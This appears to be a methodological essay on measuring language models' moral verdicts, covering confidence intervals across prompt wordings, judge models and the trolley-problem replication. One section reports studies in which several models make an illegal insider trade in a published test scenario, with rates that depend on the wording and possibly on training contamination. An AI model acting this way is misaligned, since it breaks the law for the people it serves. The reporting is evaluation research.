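Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and warns against bootstrap intervals at that size. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. A bootstrap interval can also exclude the estimate itself when the statistic is not a simple average. Didenko and colleagues found that rankings of models agreed across topics at 0.65 on one scale, but the 95% interval ran from 0.45 to 0.63 because redrawing the scenarios added noise to the rankings and lowered their agreement.

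A parametric bootstrap fits a statistical model, such as a normal distribution of wording rates with an average of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.24, and then simulates new wordings and answers from it. It can produce rates that the researcher never observed, but it treats the estimated standard deviation as if it were exact. In Dana's case, the margin is again about ±0.21. Under the normal model, the interval's coverage is about 88% with five wordings and 81% with three.

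The simulation does worst when a study's wordings happen to agree. If the estimated variance between wordings is zero, every simulated wording has the same rate and the interval shrinks to the pooled one. With three wordings, the estimated standard deviation is less than half the true one about 22% of the time. A better version calculates a standard error for each simulated dataset and divides the difference between the dataset's average and 0.64 by that standard error. The spread of these ratios replaces the 1.96, which restores the larger multiplier of the t interval.

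### Bayesian hierarchical models

A Bayesian hierarchical model assumes that the wording rates come from a shared distribution and estimates that distribution together with the rates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), which argues against normal-approximation intervals for fewer than a few hundred data points, gives one for questions grouped into tasks. With wordings in place of tasks, it has these parts:

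- θ, the average rate over wordings, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 before the researcher sees any data.
- *d* measures how alike the wordings are. It starts with a Gamma(1, 1) distribution, which has an average of 1.
- Each wording's rate comes from a Beta distribution with an average of θ and a variance of θ(1 − θ)/(*d* + 1).
- Each answer endorses reporting with the probability given by its wording's rate.

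To fit the model, the software draws 10,000 pairs of θ and *d* from their starting distributions and weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed counts. For Dana's dilemma, the 95% interval for θ is roughly 0.36 to 0.80. Its centre is about 0.60 because the starting assumptions pull the estimate slightly towards one half.

The model keeps every rate between 0 and 1, and it can handle wordings with different numbers of usable answers. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recommend a similar model partly because it reduces the noise from tasks with few questions. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) extends the approach to prompt templates, using a small number of trials to estimate how much performance varies between them.

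With three to five wordings, the interval depends heavily on the starting distribution for *d*. At *d* = 1 and an average of 0.5, wording rates have a standard deviation of 0.35, so this model starts from the assumption that wording matters a great deal. This is cautious, but a researcher who started with a much higher *d* could get a narrower interval from the same answers. The study should therefore publish the starting distributions and show the interval under at least one alternative.

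### Both option orders

If each wording has equal numbers of answers in both option orders, the researcher should average the two orders for each wording and then calculate the interval from those averages. A bootstrap should keep the two orders of a wording together. Drawing them separately could produce a dataset with only one order, which would add the order effect that the design removed back into the error.

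Counting each combination of wording and order as a separate wording makes the interval too narrow. Sam's dilemma about the false expenses claim had rates of 0.80 and 0.66 in the two option orders under one wording, and 0.58 and 0.44 under the other. An analyst who treated these as four independent results would report 0.62 ± 0.24. But there are only two wordings, which average 0.73 and 0.51. With one degree of freedom, the t multiplier is 12.7 and the margin is ±1.40, wider than the whole scale from 0 to 1. Two wordings can show that wording matters but are too few to give a useful interval for the average over all wordings.

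### Rates near 0 or 1

The usual formula gives an interval of zero width when all ten answers are identical. The Wilson interval, which contains every true rate consistent with the observed share, runs from 0.72 to 1 for the same answers.

Suppose a model gives the same verdict in all 100 runs of each of five wordings of a dilemma. The t interval and the cluster bootstrap interval both have zero width, yet an untested wording could still reverse the verdict. If 45% of acceptable wordings did so, five wordings drawn at random would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ = 0.05). Agreement across five wordings is therefore weak evidence that rewording never changes the verdict.

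The t interval can also extend below 0 or above 1. Rates of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.6 average 0.92, with a margin of ±0.22, so the upper limit is 1.14. Cutting the interval off at 1 removes the impossible values but does not correct the lower limit. Working in log-odds keeps the limits between 0 and 1, but a rate of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds. The Bayesian model avoids both problems because it works with counts.

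### Comparing two models on the same wordings

When two models answer the same wordings, they should be compared using one confidence interval for the difference between their rates. Suppose a second model has rates of 0.70, 0.72, 0.54, 0.48 and 0.16 on Dana's five wordings, an average of 0.52. Its own interval is 0.24 to 0.80, which overlaps almost completely with the first model's.

The five differences are 0.20, 0.08, 0.16, 0.02 and 0.14. They average 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.07, which gives a margin of ±0.09. The first model therefore endorses reporting more often across wordings like these, although each model's average is very uncertain. If the analyst treated the two sets of rates as unrelated despite their shared wordings, the margin would be ±0.34. Arawjo recommends intervals for differences because noise that affects both models cancels out.

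Several models can share one bootstrap if they all answered the same prompts. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) draws one set of prompts in each round, scores every model on it and ranks the models again, which shows how often their ranking changes. Some models in that study completed only part of the full prompt set, so the paper limits each paired test to the prompts that both models completed.

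Comparing many pairs of models also produces false differences. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equal, about two of the 45 intervals would still exclude zero. Evalstats widens its intervals to allow for the number of comparisons.

### Surveys with many dilemmas

An interval for Dana's dilemma cannot apply to other dilemmas, because one dilemma gives no information about how much dilemmas differ. The invented survey of one model on 20 dilemmas, with five shared wordings and four repeats each, can support wider claims. Its mean squares were 1.11 for dilemmas, 0.27 for wordings, 0.31 for their interaction and 0.15 for repeats. Dividing the mean squares relevant to each claim by 400, the number of answers, gives the variance of the overall average under that claim.

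| The average should apply to | Variance of the average | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| These dilemmas in these wordings | 0.15/400 | ±0.04 |
| These dilemmas in any acceptable wording | 0.27/400 | ±0.07 |
| Any dilemma of this kind in these wordings | 1.11/400 | ±0.11 |
| Any dilemma of this kind in any acceptable wording | (1.11 + 0.27 − 0.31)/400 | ±0.11 |

The last two margins are almost equal because the wordings had no detectable effect on the overall average in this survey.

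When a shared wording does have such an effect, adding dilemmas can make the interval less trustworthy. Suppose each survey uses one template, templates shift a model's average by a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 across dilemmas. The analyst calculates the interval using only the variation across dilemmas. With 20 dilemmas, the interval is wide enough to include most template effects, and its coverage is 93%. Coverage falls to 83% with 100 dilemmas and 33% with 2,000, because the interval narrows while the template's effect stays the same size.

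Messing demonstrates the same effect in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Each simulated study used one wording, one judge model and one temperature, chosen at random. The coverage of the simple interval fell from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000. Allowing for wording raised coverage to about 52%, adding judges raised it to about 84%, and adding temperature brought it to the intended level. Messing made the three effects equally large so that each step would be visible, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism rather than typical values.

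The problem is milder in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. Messing had judge models score the same pairs of answers. Confidence intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 pairs, but coverage fell to 78% with 2,000.

### Coverage in safety and ideology ratings

Messing also checked coverage on two tasks in which judge models rated text. In the safety task, three judges classified 141 answers by four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, as safe or unsafe. In the ideology task, three judges rated 150 texts by language models from 1 to 5 for how conservative they were.

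Each task used five wordings of the instructions, three judges and three temperatures, which makes 45 set-ups with eight repeats each. For each set-up, Messing used the spread between items to calculate the interval that a researcher with only that set-up would report, then checked whether it contained the average over all 45. A second interval also included the variance from wording, judges and temperature.

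| Task | Coverage with all sources included | Coverage with items only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 93% | 80% |
| Ideology | 93% | 49% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge test | 93% | 93% |

On the ideology task, if a researcher had picked one set-up and reported the usual interval, it would have missed the overall average about half the time. Differences in the judges' overall leniency can cause this even though they made up only 1.7% of the variance of a single rating. They typically shifted ratings by about 0.14 points on the five-point scale, while the interval's margin was about 0.17 points. Averaging over 150 texts made the margin small by shrinking the differences between texts, but it left each judge's leniency unchanged.

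These percentages come from only three judges per task, so the 45 set-ups are far from independent, and other judges could give quite different coverage. The corrected interval reached 93% partly because Messing estimated the variance from the same set-ups that defined the target.

Messing left out a version of the ideology task in which judges chose between two texts. Claude Haiku chose the first text in 5% to 15% of comparisons, GPT-4o in 22% to 34%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 55% to 71%. The average of 34% describes none of the three well. Messing concludes that researchers should find out why the judges disagree rather than widen the interval.

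### When wording matters less than the judge

In the safety task, the interaction between item and judge contributed 44% of the variance of a single classification, while the interaction between item and wording contributed only about 4%. Another version of the paper instead divides up the variance of the overall safety rate. In that analysis, wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%, but differences in how wording affected each judge contributed 12.4%.

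A low share for wording also depends on which wordings the study includes. On the knowledge test, four wordings accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average. Messing had excluded a fifth wording, which produced many cut-off responses because it did not tell the model to answer with a letter. Including it and scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

Messing's 4% comes from varying the instructions to a judge that was classifying finished text, whereas a moral survey rewrites the case that the model has to decide. The figure is therefore little reassurance to researchers who reword moral dilemmas. Libert and colleagues found gaps of up to 99 percentage points between wordings of such cases. Messing's result is more relevant to the step where a judge extracts verdicts from free text, although the size of the problem there depends on the task. Huang's two judges,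 for example, almost never disagreed about which option an answer endorsed.

A judge's errors need correcting even when it agrees closely with people. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's bias from a sample that people have also labelled. Suppose a judge produced Dana's rate of 0.64, and a person checked a random 100 of the 500 answers. The judge had wrongly counted five as endorsing reporting and missed two that did, so its rate was 3 points too high in that sample, and the corrected rate is 0.61. For the five exact prompts, the margin grows from ±0.04 to about ±0.06, because the bias is estimated imprecisely from only 100 answers.

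### Two published choices

Huang calculated intervals by resampling the dilemmas while keeping the question forms, repeats and model settings fixed. The intervals therefore show how much a result might change with other dilemmas, but not with other ways of asking. The estimate of GPT-5.6-Luna's tendency to affirm was +0.42, with an interval of 0.27 to 0.58, but estimates ranged from +0.16 to +0.42 across five pairs of answer labels and three levels of reasoning. The interval applies only to the labels, question forms and reasoning setting that produced it. Huang also systematically varied option order and the direction of the question, so their average effects do not distort the estimates.

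Didenko and colleagues also redrew only the scenarios, but they say which sources of variation their intervals include. They report agreement between repeated answers separately and state that prompt wording is out of scope. Readers can therefore see that the intervals are too narrow for a claim about other wordings.

Option order is a more serious gap in their study. The main survey printed the options in one fixed order. Among items where the authors could identify the value an option expressed, the value they were counting came second in 91.5%. A model that favours second options would score higher on that value in every redrawn dataset, so the intervals could not reveal the problem. A pilot found no substantial order effect, but its records omit the sample size and effect size. Didenko and colleagues disclose all of this and plan to repeat part of the survey with both orders.

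Some benchmarks' confidence intervals include even fewer sources of variance. The intervals on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer, were based only on repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. They separated 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added variation between tasks and between the programs that run the models, no pair remained separate.

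### What a report should state

Readers need to know which conditions the researcher allowed to vary, because this choice can change the result. With four wordings and three models as raters, Kishore found a generalizability coefficient of 0.93 for a claim about language models in general and 0.98 for a claim about those three models only. Both figures are legitimate, but the higher one supports a narrower claim.

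Drawing on Kishore's and Messing's checklists, a report on moral verdicts should give:

- the claim that the interval supports: these prompts, other wordings, other dilemmas, or some combination
- which facets the analysis treated as fixed and which as samples, with the number of levels of each
- the method, including the multiplier or starting distributions, and any correction for multiple comparisons
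- the exact text of every prompt, who wrote the wordings, and how reviewers checked that they were equivalent
- how many answers used each option order, and whether every wording had both
- the model's full name and version, its settings, and the dates of the calls
- how the researcher extracted verdicts and counted refusals
- the estimated variance components, with their own intervals.

A result for Dana's dilemma could then read: "The model endorsed reporting at an average rate of 0.64 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.94, t distribution with four degrees of freedom). The interval applies to other wordings like the five listed, with each option first in half of the answers. It does not apply to other dilemmas or dates."

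The report should also publish the number of answers for each verdict under every wording and order. Messing points out that studies that varied their prompts as a robustness check can use such data to calculate corrected intervals later. Readers can also check how much the result depends on the choice of wordings. In Dana's case, leaving out the wording that says Dana only "suspects" the colleague changes the result from 0.64 ± 0.30 to 0.73 ± 0.27.

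## How studies with one prompt misstate what models favour

A researcher who asks a moral question in only one form can make five kinds of error:

- The level can be wrong. In Dana's dilemma about the altered exam mark, wording 1 alone gives a rate of 90% for reporting the colleague, while the average over the five wordings is 64%.
- The direction can be wrong. Wording 5 gives a rate of 30%, which suggests that the model usually does not recommend reporting.
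- The ranking of models can be wrong, because a wording may raise one model's rate and lower another's.
- The precision can be false, because the margin of error reflects only repeats of one prompt.
- The researcher can mistake a refusal for a moral position, for example by reading a shortage of "yes" answers as a preference for "no".

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these papers, 45 dealt in some way with how the presentation of a scenario affects the answers, and only 28 measured whether verdicts stay consistent across similar scenarios or repeated questions.

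### Two prompts and a "utilitarian turn"

Utilitarianism judges an act by its overall consequences, so it favours sacrificing one person to save five. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best outcome, for instance because they violate a person's rights. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked whether OpenAI's models give more utilitarian answers as they get better at reasoning. They compared GPT-4o, which answers directly, with o1-mini, which reasons before it answers.

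The study used the trolley problem, with five people on one track and one on the other, and the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Each dilemma had one prompt, which named the dilemma without describing it. The trolley prompt included the question "Should I pull the lever?" and a request for a yes or no and the number of people who would die. Each model received each prompt 1,000 times.

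| | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trolley | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| o1-mini, trolley | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| o1-mini, footbridge | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

Pfeffer and colleagues called this "clear evidence for a systematic shift in ethical stances", but acknowledged that they had not varied the prompts to test for consistency and called for a much larger research programme. Two of them had found inconsistent answers in an earlier study. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in several wordings whether to sacrifice one life to save five, and it argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against.

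Sampling noise cannot explain the trolley result, since the gap between the two models is about 28 standard errors. But that calculation applies only to the prompt the study used.

### The trolley problem in other words

Himmelreich repeated the study in March 2026 with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini. o3-mini was the closest successor to o1-mini, which OpenAI had retired. Besides the original prompts, Himmelreich tried three main variants, with 100 requests per model for each. One asked for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No", one described the scenario in full, and one asked whether the act was "morally permissible". The table shows how often each model endorsed pulling the lever.

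| Trolley prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| "No or Yes" | 14% | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| Described in full | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| "Morally permissible" | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

On the original prompt, both reasoning models look far more utilitarian than GPT-4o. The gap disappears when the prompt describes the scenario or asks about permissibility. With the full description, GPT-4o looks slightly more utilitarian than o3, which refused 6% of the time.

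Results from the original prompt also show that a small margin of error can be misleading. Pfeffer and colleagues' figure of 41.5% has a margin of about 3 percentage points, but the same prompt and version of GPT-4o gave 30.3% and then 14% in Himmelreich's two sessions. None of these intervals comes close to the 99% or 100% that other wordings produced. Libert and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their dilemma about a financial service's use of data, where the standard deviation across five paraphrases was, for several models, about ten times the standard error for a single paraphrase.

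### What the refusals explain

In the second session, GPT-4o refused or took no clear position in 69% of its answers to the original trolley prompt. It never did so when given the full description or the permissibility question. Himmelreich concludes that the low "yes" rate reflected safety refusals triggered by the advice-seeking "Should I?" rather than a deontological commitment.

The results do not fully support that explanation. The prompt with the full description also includes the question "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o answered it every time. Evasive answers were common only when a prompt named the dilemma without describing it and also included a question about what "I" should do. Some of GPT-4o's replies contained a question about which version of the scenario the user meant, so missing detail probably contributed. The two prompts that removed the evasions also left out the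 request for the number of deaths. That request cannot be the whole cause, because 44% of the answers to another variant without it were still evasive.

Among the answers that took a side on the original prompt, 57% were "yes" in Pfeffer and colleagues' data and 59% in Himmelreich's first session, so the difference in the two studies' headline rates came mainly from how often GPT-4o avoided the question. When Himmelreich asked "Should you pull the lever?", only 3% of the answers were evasive, while 59% were "no" and 38% were "yes". A researcher who used only that prompt would have reported that GPT-4o usually opposes pulling the lever.

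Even the refusal rate depends on how a refusal is defined. Many of GPT-4o's replies began with an apology and then discussed the dilemma at length. In the first session, the refusal rate was 13.7% if those replies counted as discussion and 43.6% if they counted as refusals. The "yes" and "no" rates were the same under both definitions.

GPT-4o-mini matters to Himmelreich's argument because it almost always endorsed pulling the lever, even though it does not reason before answering. When Himmelreich changed the answers so that "yes" meant leaving the lever alone, GPT-4o-mini still answered "yes" 91% of the time, while the other three models almost never did. GPT-4o-mini's high rate of endorsement may therefore come from a tendency to answer "yes" to questions about the trolley problem. Reversing the printed order of the answers would not expose this tendency, just as balanced audits missed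 GPT-5.6-Luna's tendency to affirm.

### The footbridge result that partly survived

The footbridge results support the original finding more strongly. The table shows how often each model endorsed pushing the man, with refusal rates above 2% in brackets.

| | Original | "No or Yes" | Described in full | "Morally permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
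| o3-mini | 2% (86%) | 2% (52%) | 71% | 53% |
| o3 | 5% (55%) | 6% (28%) | 43% (30%) | 9% (3%) |

In 400 answers, GPT-4o never endorsed pushing the man, and at least 97% of its answers to each version were a plain "no". The reasoning models endorsed it more often under every wording, although on the original prompt the differences were too small to detect with 100 requests. With the full description, the differences were 43 and 71 percentage points. Pfeffer and colleagues were therefore right that some reasoning models give more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o in this dilemma.

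The broader claim about reasoning did not hold. GPT-4o-mini endorsed pushing more often than any other model when asked whether it was permissible, but never when the prompt described the scenario and asked "Should I?". A study with only one of these prompts would rank it either first or joint last, depending on which it used.

How a study counts refusals also affects its results. Pfeffer and colleagues left them out of their graph, which raised o1-mini's rate for pushing the man from 40% to 60%. In Himmelreich's 1,000 requests with the original prompt, o3-mini refused 88.5% of the time and said "yes" 3.4% of the time, so leaving out refusals would raise the "yes" rate to about 30%. Himmelreich also found 28 answers in Pfeffer and colleagues' data that don't show whether o1-mini favours pushing the man, because the model treated the footbridge question as a real crisis and directed the user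 to mental health services.

### Whether "should" and "permissible" ask the same thing

Some of this variation may come from real differences between the questions rather than measurement error. A person who thinks that pulling the lever and leaving it alone are both acceptable could answer "yes" to "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" and "no" to "Should I pull the lever?", because the first is about whether the act is allowed and the second is about what to do. GPT-4o-mini's footbridge answers fit this pattern, with 92% "yes" on permissibility and at most 7% on "Should I?".

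The objection does not explain GPT-4o's trolley answers. Its "yes" rate rose from 14% to 100% when the prompt described the scenario, even though the question in both versions was "Should I pull the lever?" The description only stated the standard facts of the case, which the original prompt left the model to recall.

o3's answers about the footbridge are also inconsistent. If a person should do something, it must be permissible, so a consistent respondent would say "yes" to the permissibility question at least as often as to "Should I?". o3 endorsed pushing in 43% of answers to the described "Should I?" version but said it was permissible in only 9%. Refusals do not explain the gap, because the rates among answers that took a side were 61% and 9%. For o3-mini, the rates were 71% and 53%. The two prompts differ in the amount of description as well as in the moral term, so the cause of the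 conflict is uncertain.

It is safest to treat "should" and "permissible" as separate questions, word each in several ways, and report their results separately. "Should you pull the lever?" also needs its own category, because it could be about what an AI system should do. Even without the "permissible" and "should you" wordings, GPT-4o's trolley rates are still 14%, 14% and 100%.

Even a consistent "yes" would be limited evidence of utilitarianism. Himmelreich cites psychological research in which people's willingness to sacrifice one person was sometimes linked to selfish attitudes rather than to impartial concern for everyone's welfare. The study also covers only OpenAI models, all now old.

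### A published test of insider trading

Using a published prompt makes a study easier to compare with earlier work, but that prompt may not be typical of how the case could be described. One example is the insider-trading test that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn released in 2023 and Libert and colleagues later varied. In the original prompt, the company is struggling and the model receives a tip about an unannounced merger.

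Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), who also co-wrote Libert and colleagues' paper, first reported the experiment in *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*. The experiment ran the published text and 36 reformulations 300 times each on seven models. Some reformulations changed one feature, and others rewrote the whole scenario.

Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B never made the illegal trade. Among the four models that did, the gap between each model's highest and lowest trading rates ranged from 49 percentage points for Qwen3 to 89 for Llama 3.3. When Libert and colleagues repeated runs of 300 trials at a fixed temperature, the results differed by only 3 to 10 points, about as much as sampling noise would produce.

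All four models that traded illegally did so more often with the published text than they did on average with the reformulations. A study that used only this text would overstate how often these models break the law and exaggerate the difference between them and the other three.

For the three models that never traded, the published text gives the right result for this scenario, but a researcher who tested only that text could not know this. With no violations in 300 runs, the true rate for that exact prompt is probably below 1%, but the rate under other wordings could be higher. Llama 3.3 had a rate of 0% under some versions, and a researcher who tested only one of those would have grouped it with Claude and GPT-5.

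Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* extended the comparison to 200 variants of different lengths and ran each 100 times. Llama 3.3 made the trade more than 85% of the time with the published text and about 1% with much shorter versions. Qwen 3 made it about 31% of the time with the published text, about as often with versions of similar length, and almost never with much shorter ones. Claude Sonnet 4 again never made the trade.

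Aithos suspects that the newer models learned the behaviour from the published scenario during training, although the dataset carried a marker meant to keep it out of training data. But Claude Haiku 3, which Aithos says should not have been trained on the published text, also had its highest rates near that text. For older models, Aithos suggests that the published combination of length, structure and framing happens to be especially good at producing the trade. Selection could have the same effect, because if researchers revise a scenario until a model misbehaves and then publish that version, most rewrites will produce less misbehaviour.

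The shorter versions are also harder to interpret because they must leave something out. If they omit some of the pressure on the company, they change the circumstances as well as the wording, and Scheurer and colleagues found that the amount of pressure affects the rate. *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, a shorter account of the same experiment, describes the cause as an open question.

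### Choosing a prompt after seeing the answers

A researcher who tries several prompts and reports only one can choose the conclusion. In the trolley problem, a researcher could make GPT-4o look utilitarian by describing the scenario in full, evasive by using the original prompt, or opposed to the sacrifice by asking "Should you pull the lever?" All three results would come from genuine answers, and a reader who saw only one couldn't tell that the researcher had selected it.

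The average size of the distortion is easy to calculate. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing gives this formula for a developer who tries *K* set-ups and reports the best:

expected inflation = expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws × standard deviation between set-ups.

The highest of five draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. In Dana's dilemma, the standard deviation between wordings was 0.24, so a researcher who tried five wordings and reported the highest rate would overstate the average by about 0.28. The actual highest rate, 0.90, was 0.26 above the average. Reporting the lowest would understate the average by a similar amount. If the researcher chose among five set-ups, each averaged over five wordings, the standard deviation would fall to 0.11 and the expected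 overstatement to about 0.12.

This kind of selection happens in practice. Messing cites research showing that Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before the model's launch and published only the highest-scoring one.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much such choices matter when social scientists use language models to label texts. They had 18 models label the data for 37 tasks, with five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, using both the models' labels and human labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the models' labels produced a false difference, missed a real one or reversed its direction.

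For the best models, about 31% of conclusions were wrong. This figure is the average of two error rates, one for hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference and one for those where they did. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, found a false difference in 25.7% of the first group. In the second group, it missed the difference in 32.4% and reversed it in 5.0%, so its overall error rate is (25.7 + 32.4 + 5.0)/2, or about 32%. Random conclusions would be wrong about 62% of the time by the same measure.

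The 31% estimates the risk for a researcher who picks one reasonable set-up without looking at the results. A researcher who deliberately selects a set-up for its results can reach a false conclusion far more often. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4% of hypotheses. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination reversed it in 68.3% of cases. With only the seven best models, a false difference could still be found for 69.7% of hypotheses. These figures come from varying both the model and the prompt, so they overstate what a researcher could achieve by changing the prompt alone.

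The 31% also includes some disagreements that matter little. If human labels give a *p*-value of 0.049 and a model's labels give 0.051, the study counts the model's conclusion as wrong because the two values fall on opposite sides of 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance. Error rates were much higher near that threshold, where the risk of a false difference approached 70%. The models are also old now, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones.

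Baumann and colleagues report that prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the variation that their analysis could explain. They compared prompts with and without examples, and short prompts with detailed ones. None of these styles was reliably safer. The analysis did not measure how often two paraphrases lead to different conclusions, so it need not contradict the large effects of wording in other studies.

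Moral surveys have no set of correct labels, so nobody can calculate the equivalent of the 31%. The same remedy still applies. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts before collecting data, and report every combination they tried. Himmelreich also recommends registration but did not register the replication. The main article gives results for four of the seven trolley wordings. The "Should you?" result, which fits poorly with the conclusion that the models converge on utilitarian answers, appears only in the supplement. Readers can judge its importance because Himmelreich published the results for all seven wordings.

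### When one prompt is enough

One prompt is adequate when the claim is about that prompt. A company whose product always sends the same question needs to know how the model answers that question. One prompt can also show that a behaviour is possible, such as illegal trading by Llama 3.3. Researchers tracking changes in a model over time should keep the prompt fixed, although their results may not apply to other wordings.

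A small pilot can show whether it is risky to base a general claim about what a model favours on one prompt. Pfeffer and colleagues made 4,000 requests. If they had sent GPT-4o ten more, with the trolley problem described in full, it would almost certainly have answered "yes" all ten times, compared with about four times in ten for their original prompt.

The pilot has to include every model and dilemma in the study. On the trolley problem, o3-mini's answer was "yes" every time under all four wordings, so a pilot with only that model would have missed GPT-4o's instability, as would a pilot of GPT-4o on only the footbridge dilemma. The wordings should also differ as real users' questions do, such as in whether they name a case or describe it, and not only in a few synonyms.

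A pilot needs more wordings to establish that a verdict is stable than to reveal that it changes. GPT-4o opposed pushing the man under all four footbridge wordings, but four wordings are weak evidence of stability. For a 95% chance of including at least one reversal, the researcher needs 14 wordings if 20% of acceptable wordings reverse the verdict, and 29 if 10% do. With one call in each option order, 29 wordings take only 58 calls.

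Such a pilot detects wordings that nearly always reverse the verdict, but it can miss smaller changes. A wording that lowers a rate from 100% to 80% still produces two answers that match the original verdict 64% of the time. A study that reports exact rates therefore needs enough repeats to estimate the standard deviation between wordings. If the standard deviation is 0.03, one prompt will usually give a rate within 6 percentage points of the average, which is accurate enough for many purposes. One prompt is not enough for Dana's dilemma, where the standard deviation is 0.24.

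A comparison between models depends on how much the difference between them varies across wordings. In the earlier comparison, the first model's rate was higher than the second's on each of Dana's five wordings, by between 0.02 and 0.20. A researcher who used only one of those wordings would have ranked the two models correctly, but could have reported either a negligible difference or a large one.

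## Whether an average over wordings reveals a stance

In Dana's dilemma about the altered exam mark, a model endorsed reporting the colleague at rates from 0.3 to 0.9 across five wordings, with an average of 0.64. A researcher might conclude that 0.64 is the model's stance and that the differences between wordings are measurement error. That argument has three premises:

1. The five wordings ask the same moral question.
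2. The model has a disposition on that question that does not depend on the wording.
3. The average over these five wordings estimates that disposition.

Any set of rates has an average, and each rate equals that average plus some deviation. The universe score, which is the average over all acceptable wordings, therefore exists even for a model that has no view of the case, so calculating it does not show that the model has a stance.

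### Whether the wordings ask the same question

According to Kishore, deciding which prompts to treat as equivalent is a substantive choice, not a technical one. For moral dilemmas it can also be an ethical choice, because moral theories disagree about which features of a case matter.

The narrator's voice is one such feature. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that changing it flipped far more verdicts than surface edits did. They acknowledge that such rewrites can subtly alter how much agency a story implies, how prominent people's intentions are and how distant the people seem, and that these changes can be morally relevant. In one of their examples, "I dated my ex" became "The main person dated their partner", which makes the break-up less prominent in a story about a gift.

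The narrator of another of their posts had questioned a girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, because caffeine made her anxious. The post ended by asking whether the narrator was in the wrong. When an edit replaced that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming the narrator. Someone who judges acts only by their effects would call this an error, since the conversation about the tea had not changed, but someone who thinks blame depends partly on a person's attitude could call it reasonable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the edit as possible new evidence, not as an equivalent wording.

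*ABHBench* (2026) tested a larger change, making the model an onlooker instead of the one who acts. In one set of prompts, it told the model that it was an android and measured how often the model decided to shoot. A second set described the android in the third person and kept the scenario, dialogue, answer labels and images the same. The decisions changed, and the paper concludes that third-person results "cannot stand in for first-person behavior". If only outcomes matter, this looks inconsistent, because the shot has the same consequences either way. On other views, people have reasons not to kill that an onlooker does not share, so a model could refuse to shoot and still prefer that the android did without being inconsistent. The third-person prompts also asked for an observer's preference instead of a decision, so the two versions are arguably different questions.

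Philosophers have debated the same difference in people. *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions* (Nadelhoffer and Feltz, 2008) treats it as a framing effect that gives a reason to distrust moral intuitions. A later study with high statistical power, described in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments (guest post)*, found that the effect is probably not real in either moral philosophers or laypeople. Neither result settles whether the difference should matter.

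Researchers can avoid taking sides on whether a contested feature matters morally by treating it as a fixed facet and reporting a separate rate for each version. Suppose a model endorses telling the manager about the false expenses claim at an average rate of 0.80 when a coworker tells the story and 0.40 when Sam does. The average of 0.60 is a reasonable summary if the narrator is morally irrelevant. If the narrator matters, the two versions pose different moral questions, and the average doesn't describe the model's response to either. Readers who hold either view can use a report that gives both rates.

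But disagreement about what is morally relevant cannot explain every difference between wordings. Libert and colleagues argue that no moral framework could justify the gaps of up to 99 percentage points between their paraphrases.

### Whether the wordings share a disposition

Libert and colleagues propose two hypotheses that fit their data. The first is that the model has an underlying policy, which each wording reveals with some error. The errors might come from competing objectives or limits to the model's moral reasoning. The second is that there is no underlying policy to recover. A language model predicts each token from the exact text it receives, so the wording and the facts of the case both determine the verdict. The variation between wordings is then part of the policy itself.

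Testing more wordings of the same dilemma will not show which hypothesis is right. The average verdict approaches a fixed value under both hypotheses as the number of randomly drawn wordings grows, so a stable average is not evidence of a disposition.

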